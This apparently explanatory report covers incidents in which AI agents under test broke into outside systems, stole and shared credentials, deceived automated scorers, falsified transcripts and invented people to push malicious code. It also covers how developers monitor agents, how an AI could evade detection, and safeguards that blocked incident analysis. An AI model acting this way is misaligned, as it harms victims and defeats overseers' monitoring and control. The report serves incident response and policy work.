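Agents first obtained internal credentials from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. They posted the credentials on the message board 26 minutes later, and agents working on other tasks later used them. That same day, agents started running commands on a Hugging Face machine. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

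### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a language model that sorts the company's security alerts spotted the attack. But 11 July was a Saturday, and the response was slow. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several monitoring systems produced signals, but these were given too low a priority and nobody connected them in time. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says that Hugging Face's system did connect the signals but failed to alert the on-call team.

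The agents carried out 44% of their recorded actions on that Saturday. They were inside for almost two and a half days. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut off their access.

Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents had attacked it when it published a notice on 16 July advising users to replace their access keys. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

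On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, this time about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems. This activity had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the attack when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, along with an outside account that appeared in OpenAI's investigation.

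The companies compared a few indicators and learned within a day that they were investigating the same attack. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July included none of these indicators. If Hugging Face had already found the server name and sent it privately to other AI companies, OpenAI could have recognised it up to four days earlier.

### Safeguards that hindered the responders

Hugging Face recovered a log of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions from a machine they had hijacked and used as a base. It first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models (Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze), but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

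The account comes from Hugging Face itself, and Fortune (2026) also reported the company's use of GLM-5.2. Another language model had already flagged the intrusion, so the safeguards hindered the analysis of the attack but not its discovery. Hugging Face did not state in its notice how much time it lost to the refusals.

Any delay at this stage still matters to other defenders, because the analysis determines what the victim can tell them. The analysis was also difficult in this case because the agents had scrambled their data, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. SANS, a security training organisation, adds that the records were full of the agents' commentary and of test code that looked like malware.

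Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack, which also avoids sending stolen credentials outside the organisation. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work, but the programme helps only those who have joined before an attack.

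### More incidents than OpenAI first reported

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role in an attack on one company. A week later it added that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts during other tests. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) contrasted this update with the 23-page report Hugging Face had just published.

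Outsiders found the next cases. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had been edited about 20 times in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and some of its employees had known for weeks (Nolan, 2026). The company then promised rules for disclosing such behaviour.

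Within days, researchers had traced agents to 12 more websites. Agents made almost 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher (Fortune, 2026). On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. They also requested a single page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, which left their queries and one person's access key in a public log.

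By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that they included four Australian government bodies. Not all of the notified organisations had suffered a break-in. OpenAI said that in some cases models had used internet access in unintended ways or its own restrictions had been too loose. It still considered the attack on Hugging Face the most severe.

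The count may rise further. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still analysing about 50 petabytes of data and had warned that the review could take months.

### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of more than 141,000 of its own hacking tests. By 30 July it had found that three of its models had compromised systems at three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts, counted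 four cases in all and notified everyone affected.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, detected its own incident sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which it deliberately allowed internet access. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

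In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. These actions began on 25 July, and on 28 July AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI warned GitHub, the site that hosted the project, before publishing its findings in early August. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* notes that a private testing company reported unauthorised actions at about the same time.

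### An espionage campaign that people directed

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. People chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each attack. The attackers got Claude to do 80% to 90% of the work by presenting it as legitimate testing for a security company. A small number of the attacks succeeded.

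Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Its public report, published on 13 November, described how the campaign worked but listed no addresses, domains or file fingerprints that other defenders could block.

In this case, Anthropic was well placed to spot the pattern because it could see the same accounts being used against every target. But it could not have seen the activity if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers.

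Attackers can also revise AI-run attacks quickly. In July 2026, the security company Sysdig reported what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack. Later that month, it found a new version that targeted companies' trained AI models, according to Fortune.

### The delays side by side

The table lists the main stages for each case. Dates are in 2026 unless marked otherwise.

| Case | First unauthorised act | First noticed by | Victim or supplier informed | Useful information for others |
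|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | OpenAI contacted it on 20 July | General warning on 16 July, technical details on 27 July |
| Takeover of OpenAI's copy of Artifactory | 26 June | OpenAI, 27 June (recognised on 5 July) | JFrog, 6 July | Software fixes by 28 July |
| OpenAI agents on wikis and other sites | By May | Some OpenAI staff, weeks before outsiders reported it | More than 100 organisations by 26 September | Public report in early September |
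| AISI's hacking exercise | 25 July | AISI's monitoring, 28 July | GitHub, by early August | Public report in early August |
| Anthropic's hacking tests | By July | Anthropic, by 30 July, after searching its records | All affected parties | Public report by 30 July |
| Espionage using Claude | By mid-September 2025 | Anthropic, mid-September 2025 | Within about ten days of detection | Public report on 13 November 2025, without indicators |

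The delays before detection ranged from about a day to months, and alert latencies were longer. Other companies could read Hugging Face's general warning after five days and its technical details after 16. An attack that doubled daily and had enough targets would have grown 32-fold by the first date and about 65,000-fold by the second. Neither figure accounts for the time readers then needed to act.

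None of these attackers was multiplying from victim to victim like a worm, so the delays did not cause losses on that scale. But the agents shared information far faster than the defenders did, taking 26 minutes to pass on Hugging Face's credentials.

AISI had the shortest gap between an alert and a decisive response, at one hour. It could stop the agents because it was running them. OpenAI could also have stopped the agents it was running on 27 June but let the test continue, so a fast monitoring tool was not enough to ensure a decisive response.

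### What one victim could have told another

Lists of internet addresses would have been of little use in the Hugging Face case because the agents never set up their own server. They sent commands and moved data through reputable public services, including more than a hundred single-use addresses on one type of service. Another company could not have blocked those services without also losing their legitimate uses.

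An earlier victim might have been able to warn Hugging Face if it had noticed the agents and looked at what they were doing. On 9 July, almost two days before they broke into Hugging Face, the agents hijacked a system that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. They used it as a base, and Hugging Face later recovered their logs from it. To give a warning, the customer would have had to work out that Hugging Face was the target, and the logs may not have made this clear so early.

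Evidence about exposed access keys could have helped more narrowly, because it is useful only to a company where the keys work. On 10 July, the agents found 14 working keys in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. Anyone who had noticed them could have told Hugging Face to cancel them.

Information about the software flaws was useful to more defenders. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) found that JFrog's release notes listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI. Every company that uses Artifactory can install the fixes, which close those flaws to any attacker. OpenAI's experience also shows the limits of closing one route at a time, since the agents found another flaw after it had blocked the first.

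Descriptions of behaviour probably stayed useful longest. Elastic, a security company, matched each stage of the attack to detection rules its customers could switch on, and said its existing rules already covered this kind of behaviour. But Elastic was judging its own product after the attack, and Hugging Face's monitoring had also produced signals without stopping the attack in time. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) circulated the lessons among security chiefs on 27 July, and hundreds of them reviewed it.

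SANS recommends planting decoys such as fake credentials, because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. An agent that uses a fake credential gives defenders a clear sign of an intruder, which would be much easier to act on than the faint signals at Hugging Face. Similar decoys could work at other companies even if the attacker changed its tools.

The clearest example of one organisation's discovery helping another came from OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. Within nine days, Anthropic found and reported three cases of its own. Anthropic needed only to know that such cases could happen and that its own records were worth searching, not an address or a file fingerprint from OpenAI. This kind of sharing is slow and depends on people, but an attacker cannot defeat it by changing servers.

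### Developers' logs as a detector

When an AI model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can record its actions and often its written reasoning. The developer has strong reason to stop an attack and may hold a running record of the attacker's plans, which no company in that position had with earlier kinds of attacker. OpenAI found that the models in the Hugging Face case wrote very openly about their attempts to deceive the test's scoring system. A victim, by contrast, usually has to infer an intruder's purpose from scattered traces.

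Hugging Face, the victim, cut the agents off six days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI's records contained much earlier evidence, but the company was not monitoring these tests in a way that brought that evidence to the right people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the same missed chances.

OpenAI has since expanded automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote so openly, but OpenAI was testing the monitor against an attack it already knew about. In June, staff let the test continue even though they had received an alert, so a change in OpenAI's rules may matter as much as the new monitor. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they cannot show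 within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated first response. A classifier looks for models that try to escape a test or unexpectedly gain internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and then alerts a person. A false positive would only interrupt a test, which is much less harmful than cutting off a hospital laboratory.

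Logs have been most useful for finding out how far a problem extends. Anthropic's four cases among 481 million transcripts would have been almost impossible to find by waiting for victims to complain. Victims often did not know whom to complain to. Hugging Face did not know which company's model had attacked it, and the maintainer who rejected the malicious code was dealing with invented people. The developer, meanwhile, may have the explanation in its logs without knowing that anyone has been harmed.

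The logs are not completely reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they checked, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see, so the two findings may concern different records. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to fool human reviewers.

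A developer also has to be willing to tell others what it finds. The wiki incident became public because the agents had left thousands of posts where anyone could read them. Some OpenAI employees already knew about it, but the owners of similar websites could not learn anything from what those employees knew.

### Incidents that nobody found

The table includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so it makes detection delays look shorter than they really are. An incident from July 2026 that takes a year to find cannot appear in a 2026 count. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR, a research organisation that studies AI risks, had documented 44 cases of agents defying their users, escaping tests or faking results. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically, because without those records nobody can estimate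 how many have been missed.

Much of the timeline also depends on companies' accounts of their own mistakes. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and read about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could examine. The earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation were outside the scope of their review, so they could not confirm what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June.

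The agents were also easy to notice. They crashed a server, filled a dormant wiki with posts and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through one message board. They were trying to pass a test and had no apparent reason to stay hidden afterward. An AI trying to stay undetected could work slowly, avoid shared message boards and keep its intentions out of its written reasoning, and the delays in the table would not apply to it. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

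## Sharing between AI developers and with governments

Anthropic searched its own test records in July 2026 because of a public announcement by OpenAI. The two companies also had a private channel for such news. In March 2025, they and other leading developers agreed to tell one another about dangerous flaws, threats and capabilities in AI models. Governments have since passed reporting laws, issued guidance and planned new bodies. Most of these arrangements are too new to have a track record, so the evidence is mainly documents about what developers may or must share.

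### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The private channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI developers. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in June 2026 that it had six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The list excludes xAI and every Chinese developer.

All six members signed the agreement by March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that they can share:

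- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functions. Examples include poisoned training data and jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share indicators, methods and the names of suspected attackers.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and "model autonomy".

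Sharing is voluntary, and only members receive the information. The Frontier Model Forum said in its February 2026 *Progress Update* on the first year that members had exchanged information in these categories, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum keeps the exchanges confidential, protects members' intellectual property and checks that they comply with competition law, which limits what rival companies may tell each other. It also planned a trial with developers outside the Forum.

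The report does not give the number of warnings or how long they took to arrive, so outsiders cannot estimate the channel's alert latency. It is also unclear how often a warning led another member to change something.

The channel's best-known use concerns model copying. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Forum about "adversarial distillation", in which an outsider asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Each developer sees only the questions sent to its own model, so sharing information could reveal that one group is behind several suspicious sets of accounts. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition and export law, and said such guidance would be especially valuable for distillation.

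### When a member's own model misbehaves

AI developers can easily cooperate against copying because any of them could be a victim. Sharing is harder when a developer's own model has broken into another company, because the developer would have to admit a failure to its competitors.

The three categories don't fit such a case well either. If OpenAI had wanted to warn the other members in June 2026 that its agents were escaping from their tests, the "threats" category would not have applied, because it covers attacks on models, not attacks by them. OpenAI might have reported the weakness in its test environment as a vulnerability, and the agents' skill at escaping as a capability of concern. But neither category is meant for an account of what the agents had done, to whom and with which stolen keys. Under the agreement, OpenAI would probably have been allowed to send a warning but not expected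 to.

Anthropic began its search only after the public announcement, which suggests that it had either received no private warning or received one that did not seem serious enough to act on.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop at NIST, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society so that all of them can learn. Incident reporting means that a company formally notifies an authority of an incident within a set time. Incident response is the work a company's own teams do with the affected parties to contain an incident and repair the damage.

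The Forum takes part in voluntary sharing but not in compulsory reporting. It warns against schemes in which sharing information could accidentally trigger a legal duty to report, since companies might then share less. It also advises against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Allowing that time is reasonable when a regulator will use the report to judge what went wrong, but other defenders may need a warning long before the analysis is complete. For example, Hugging Face could have cancelled its exposed access keys without knowing why an AI agent sought them.

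A hospital that the attacker has not yet reached does not clearly fit any of the three activities, because it does not develop AI, is not an authority, and is not yet an affected party.

### What the reporting laws require

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that makes developers of the most capable models report certain incidents:

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
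|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", such as loss of control over a model that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents of a similar kind | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
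| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" involving general-purpose models that pose systemic risks | "Without undue delay" | Duty began in August 2025, and fines became possible in August 2026 |

The EU's voluntary code of practice sets more exact deadlines for a first report. Companies that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

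These deadlines, like those for infrastructure operators, are slow compared with an attack that doubles daily, and they start only when the developer knows what has happened. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack the day after discovering it, so none of the usual deadlines would have made it report sooner.

A duty to report could have made more difference to the agents' activity on wikis, which some OpenAI employees had known about for weeks. But the posts were on a little-used website and injured nobody, so they would probably fall below the threshold of all three laws. The break-in at Hugging Face might also fall below the threshold of California's law, SB 53. That law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents did try to deceive an automated scorer,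 though lawyers could disagree about whether that qualifies.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer thought it had an even chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be $500,000 at most, which is probably less than the cost of the bad publicity.

The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, a New York state office and the EU's AI Office. These bodies would learn about dangerous incidents they might otherwise miss, but none of the three laws requires them to promptly send technical warnings to hospitals or banks. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish anonymized summaries annually from 2027.

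### The October 2026 guidance

US federal agencies have taken a wider view of what counts as an incident. In October 2026 they published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. CAISSI, the AI centre at NIST, wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, for what most people call AI.

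It defines a control incident as one in which agents, without being instructed to, take significant actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. The unauthorised message board that OpenAI discovered in June would therefore qualify as at least a near-miss. The espionage campaign that attackers ran using Claude would not qualify, because they told the model what to do.

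The last three practices in ISSSource's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026) are coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Developers should also give outsiders a way to report incidents to them. This would have helped the owner of a wiki that OpenAI's agents had filled with posts, if the owner knew whose agents they were.

The agencies also want developers to look for hidden communication between AI agents and to have outside auditors check their controls, which would help developers notice incidents sooner. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) notes that the guidance warns against relying only on AI to monitor other AI. The president of METR had told Congress that developers did almost exactly this, because their tests produce too much data for people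 to read. Some of the companies' own researchers think that hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped from tests that summer.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The objection has some merit, because the practices are mainly for the organisations that run the agents. In addition, "affected parties" are those an agent has already reached, so telling them does not by itself warn the next target.

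### Proposals for a wider system

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner proposed a national incident database in the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers could voluntarily report confirmed or suspected incidents to NIST. NIST would give all reports about one incident the same identifier, much as a CVE number identifies a software flaw, and publish suitable cases, naming victims only if they agreed. The reports themselves would be exempt from public disclosure laws.

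A NIST incident-reporting system would make it easier to count and compare incidents, which METR and others want. It would be less useful for warning others quickly, because NIST would have to review each report and consult the developer before publishing a safety incident. NIST would also have a year to set up the system.

The bill would also have the NSA share threat intelligence with AI companies that supply the federal government, in a trial lasting at least three years. But it defines threats mostly as acts by foreign adversaries, such as stealing or sabotaging models. Officials could add other relevant information, so they could warn a company about its own model, though that is not the main purpose.

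Another provision would require developers to give the NSA access to a powerful new model at least 21 days before its release, and operators of critical infrastructure could test how the model might affect their systems. A hospital's software supplier could then fix a weakness before the model was widely available. However, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during the developer's own tests, so a check tied to the release date could come too late.

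If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, when its current term ends, Warner will have to introduce it again.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a policy research organisation, had recommended much of this a year earlier in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They called for wider information sharing, asked governments to consider compulsory reporting, and wanted protected channels for developers' employees to disclose problems, which might have brought the wiki incident to light sooner.

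Their first recommendation was a shared definition of loss of control, and the documents still disagree on one. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which is much narrower than the October guidance. The choice of definition decides whether an event like the Hugging Face break-in counts:

| Source of definition | What has to happen | Would the break-in count? |
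|---|---|---|
| October 2026 guidance | Agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls | Yes |
| Warner's bill | An event materially increases the danger to life, health, property or the environment | Probably |
| Somani and colleagues | Human oversight fails to constrain an AI adequately, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences | Debatable |
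| SB 53 | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or deception that shows a greater risk of catastrophe | Probably not |
| International AI Safety Report | Nobody controls the AI, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No, since OpenAI could stop its tests |

A narrow definition makes sense for emergency powers because Gruetzemacher's most drastic measures include shutting down power grids, which no government should do in response to agents cheating on a test. The broad definition is better for early warning, since the first strikes of a misaligned AI may look minor. Gruetzemacher also recommends automatic "circuit-breakers" for accidents that happen too fast for people to decide what to do, but his framework doesn't cover detection. Circuit-breakers need a reliable signal to trigger them, so his plan depends on someone else solving detection.

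### The AI-ISAC

The US government plans a permanent body for sharing this kind of information. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which would share intelligence about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry.

Progress has been slow. Nick Andersen of CISA gave a talk, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, while the agency was still designing the council that became ANCHOR-CI. At the time, a draft memo on the AI-ISAC was circulating among government departments, and there was no timetable for creating the centre. Andersen wanted to get the design right so that companies would not feel they needed a separate group of their own, though the six members of the Frontier Model Forum already have one.

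The IT-ISAC, which serves the information technology industry, thinks a new centre is unnecessary. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created an ISAC for phishing. The IT-ISAC already has forums for discussing AI threats, and it exchanges intelligence with other sectors through the National Council of ISACs. The government can already share any information it has about such threats. The IT-ISAC has an interest in avoiding a rival, but Meserole told Congress that strengthening trusted channels would be faster than building new institutions.

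In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre, which would combine intelligence from many sources. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) describes a proposal to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, as energy already is, with CISA as its lead agency.

CISA's role is uncertain. The White House set up an AI task force in 2026 without the agency, and experts interviewed for Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) said this could hamper its work with infrastructure operators. On 12 November, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relied on Reuters.

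### One channel or many

Sharing through a single centre would require fewer agreements than sharing directly. If ten developers each made an agreement with each of twenty sector bodies, there would be 10 × 20 = 200 agreements. With a centre, there would be only 10 + 20 = 30. The centre could also employ people who understand both AI agents and network security, and it could notice when two developers report similar behaviour.

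A shared centre would be most useful for passing warnings from victims to developers. Hugging Face, for example, could have given one centre the server name from its evidence instead of asking every developer in turn. Hospital and banking ISACs are not well placed to pass on these warnings unless the main AI developers belong to them.

Existing channels have a strong advantage for warnings that travel the other way, because defenders already read them. On 1 December 2026, CISA sent *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) to subscribers to its ordinary security advisories, so a hospital that already subscribed did not have to join anything new to receive it. The document named five tools that attackers use to automate intrusions with AI agents, and reported numerous incidents at government bodies and infrastructure operators.

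According to CISA, these tools make attacks faster and more numerous but do not change the techniques or the flaws that attackers exploit. It therefore gave familiar advice, such as updating promptly, strengthening login checks and exposing fewer systems to the internet. This supports the IT-ISAC's view that AI threats should be handled with all the others. It also means a victim may be unable to tell whether an attack used AI, so a channel reserved for AI-powered attacks would miss every case that the victim took for an ordinary intrusion.

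The comparison with phishing is weaker for attacks by a misaligned AI, because the AI's developer may hold a full record of the attack. That is a good reason to include developers in the sharing system, but not to make hospitals subscribe to another feed. A small centre could collect reports from developers and victims and pass its warnings to the ISACs and CISA. This extra step would add some delay, so the centre would need to forward urgent warnings automatically.

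### From a developer's logs to a hospital

In an open letter in August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called for a "global surge" in AI-powered defence (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). They argued that defenders had only a narrow window before attacks became more sophisticated. The letter shows that developers want to help, but it is not binding and cannot replace a working route for warnings.

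Suppose a developer finds in its logs that one of its agents entered a hospital's network. The agent found a password in a public file, exploited a flaw in a scheduling program and hid its commands in traffic to a popular website. Under the October guidance, the developer would tell that hospital, notify the government and eventually publish an account. The other sixty hospitals need something different:

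- an instruction to search public files for their own passwords and cancel any they find;
- a fix or temporary filter for the scheduling program;
- a detection rule for the way the agent hid its commands.

Only the software flaw has a well-established route, through the program's maker and the CVE system. For the other two, somebody has to extract the useful details from the logs, remove the first hospital's identity and the developer's secrets, test the rule and send it to the health sector's ISAC. The reporting laws don't give anyone this job. The developer could do much of it quickly, since it has the complete sequence of actions and also has models that can draft detection rules. But its staff may not know what normal hospital traffic looks like, so the ISAC or a security vendor would have to check for false positives.

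The developer also has reason to hesitate, because a precise warning is evidence that its own model caused the harm, and CISA 2015 may not clearly protect it. The compromise described earlier for ANCHOR-CI, which protects the act of sharing but not the underlying failure, would reduce the incentive to delay the warning for legal review.

Meserole expects AI-driven attacks to hit small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government especially hard, because automation makes them worth attacking. Few of these operators have staff to study a developer's incident report. They are more likely to act if a body they already trust sends them a short notice of which password to cancel or which update to install.

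## Attackers that deceive, adapt or wait

A warning protects a hospital only if it is true, arrives before the attack and describes what the attacker will do next. The worms of 2001 and 2003 could do little to defeat such warnings except spread quickly. A capable AI could send false warnings, change its methods after each attack, read the warnings meant for its targets, or wait until it was ready to attack all of them at once.

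### False alerts

Suppose somebody falsely reports to a shared threat feed that a medical supplier's server belongs to a ransomware gang. If sixty hospitals automatically block the address, they lose contact with the supplier even though nobody has broken into any system. Once they discover the mistake, they may also stop acting on the feed's true warnings.

Automatic defences had this weakness long before language models. Costa and colleagues discuss systems that block any address that seems to be searching for victims. An attacker could search under a forged address and get the address's real owner blocked. *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (Ranade, Piplai and colleagues, 2021) describes another case, documented by the security company McAfee. Somebody uploaded altered copies of a ransomware sample to VirusTotal, and detection systems that relied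 on VirusTotal classed the copies as ransomware.

Language models made false reports easy to write. Ranade's team trained GPT-2, a small early model, on security news and technical reports, then had it write fake reports from the first sentences of real ones. Ten professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each judged 28 real and 28 fake texts. They believed 220 of the 280 fake texts and rejected 74 of the 280 real ones. Overall, they were right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They weren't allowed to look anything up, which made the task harder than their normal work. A quick search would have exposed some of the fakes, such as one that called the Chinese hacking group APT41 Russian.

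Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, tested software that picks out security reports from social media. They used GPT-4o to write posts that sounded like security warnings but described no threat. A specialised classifier accepted 97% of them as security-related. GPT-4o itself accepted 75%, and ChatGPT-5-mini 68%.

The models only had to decide whether a post was about security, so these error rates don't show that they would treat a false claim as true or block anything because of it. But fakes that get past the classifier still take up analysts' time, and they can do lasting damage if they enter the data used to retrain it. When Shafee and colleagues added fakes to the training data in stages, the classifier's performance held up until they had added about 4,500. After 9,402, its score on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness had fallen from above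 0.9 to 0.57.

AI agents can also act on what they read. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) gave security agents a false article about each of 11 real software flaws. A typical article claimed that a built-in protection made the flaw harmless. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about three well-known flaws but accepted those about seven of the eight flaws published after its training. Each article took only 30 to 60 minutes to write.

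The agents in this experiment were trying to exploit the flaws, but defenders use similar agents to decide what to repair. A false reassurance could persuade such an agent to leave a dangerous flaw open. Newer models have more knowledge, and Opus 4.6 rejected one claim that an older model had accepted. However, no model's training can have covered a flaw discovered yesterday, and warnings are most valuable for such new flaws. The agents could have checked some of the claims by examining or running the software, but none tried.

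The experiments show that deception is feasible, but they can't show how often attackers plant false reports. Shafee and colleagues note that victims rarely disclose confirmed cases, though criminals' false claims of data breaches do enter threat feeds. Shared data also contains many errors that can be explained without an attacker. Jin and colleagues found incorrect information in 19% of the entries describing attackers in public STIX data.

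### Deciding which reports to believe

Recipients can test a self-certifying alert for themselves, but not a report of a stolen password or a suspicious login. For such reports, they have to consider who sent them and whether anyone else has seen the same thing.

Accepting reports only from known senders keeps out most fabricated reports from strangers, but it also excludes reports from an unknown small clinic that happens to be the first victim. Shafee and colleagues add that lists of trusted sources go out of date and that an attacker may take over a trusted source. An AI that had stolen an ISAC member's password could send warnings in that member's name. A phone call to the member would expose many such frauds, and there is time to make one if the attack doubles daily.

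Agreement among several reporters is good evidence if they reached their conclusions separately. Suppose three hospitals each have a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless event for an attack. If their mistakes are independent, all three will misjudge the same harmless event about once in 8,000 cases, but if they all rely on the same product, it could happen once in 20.

Reporters are often less independent than they appear. *The Context Flywheel* (Plotnikov, Benhemo and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that a few members cast most of the votes in a community that votes on suspected phishing sites, and that antivirus products tend to label files alike. Detection rules spread by copying too. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* counted more than 8.4 million appearances of rules in 1,853 public collections, but the vast majority were duplicates, so a rule that appears in a hundred collections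 may reflect one person's judgement. Only 1.3% of the contributors accounted for 80% of all adoption.

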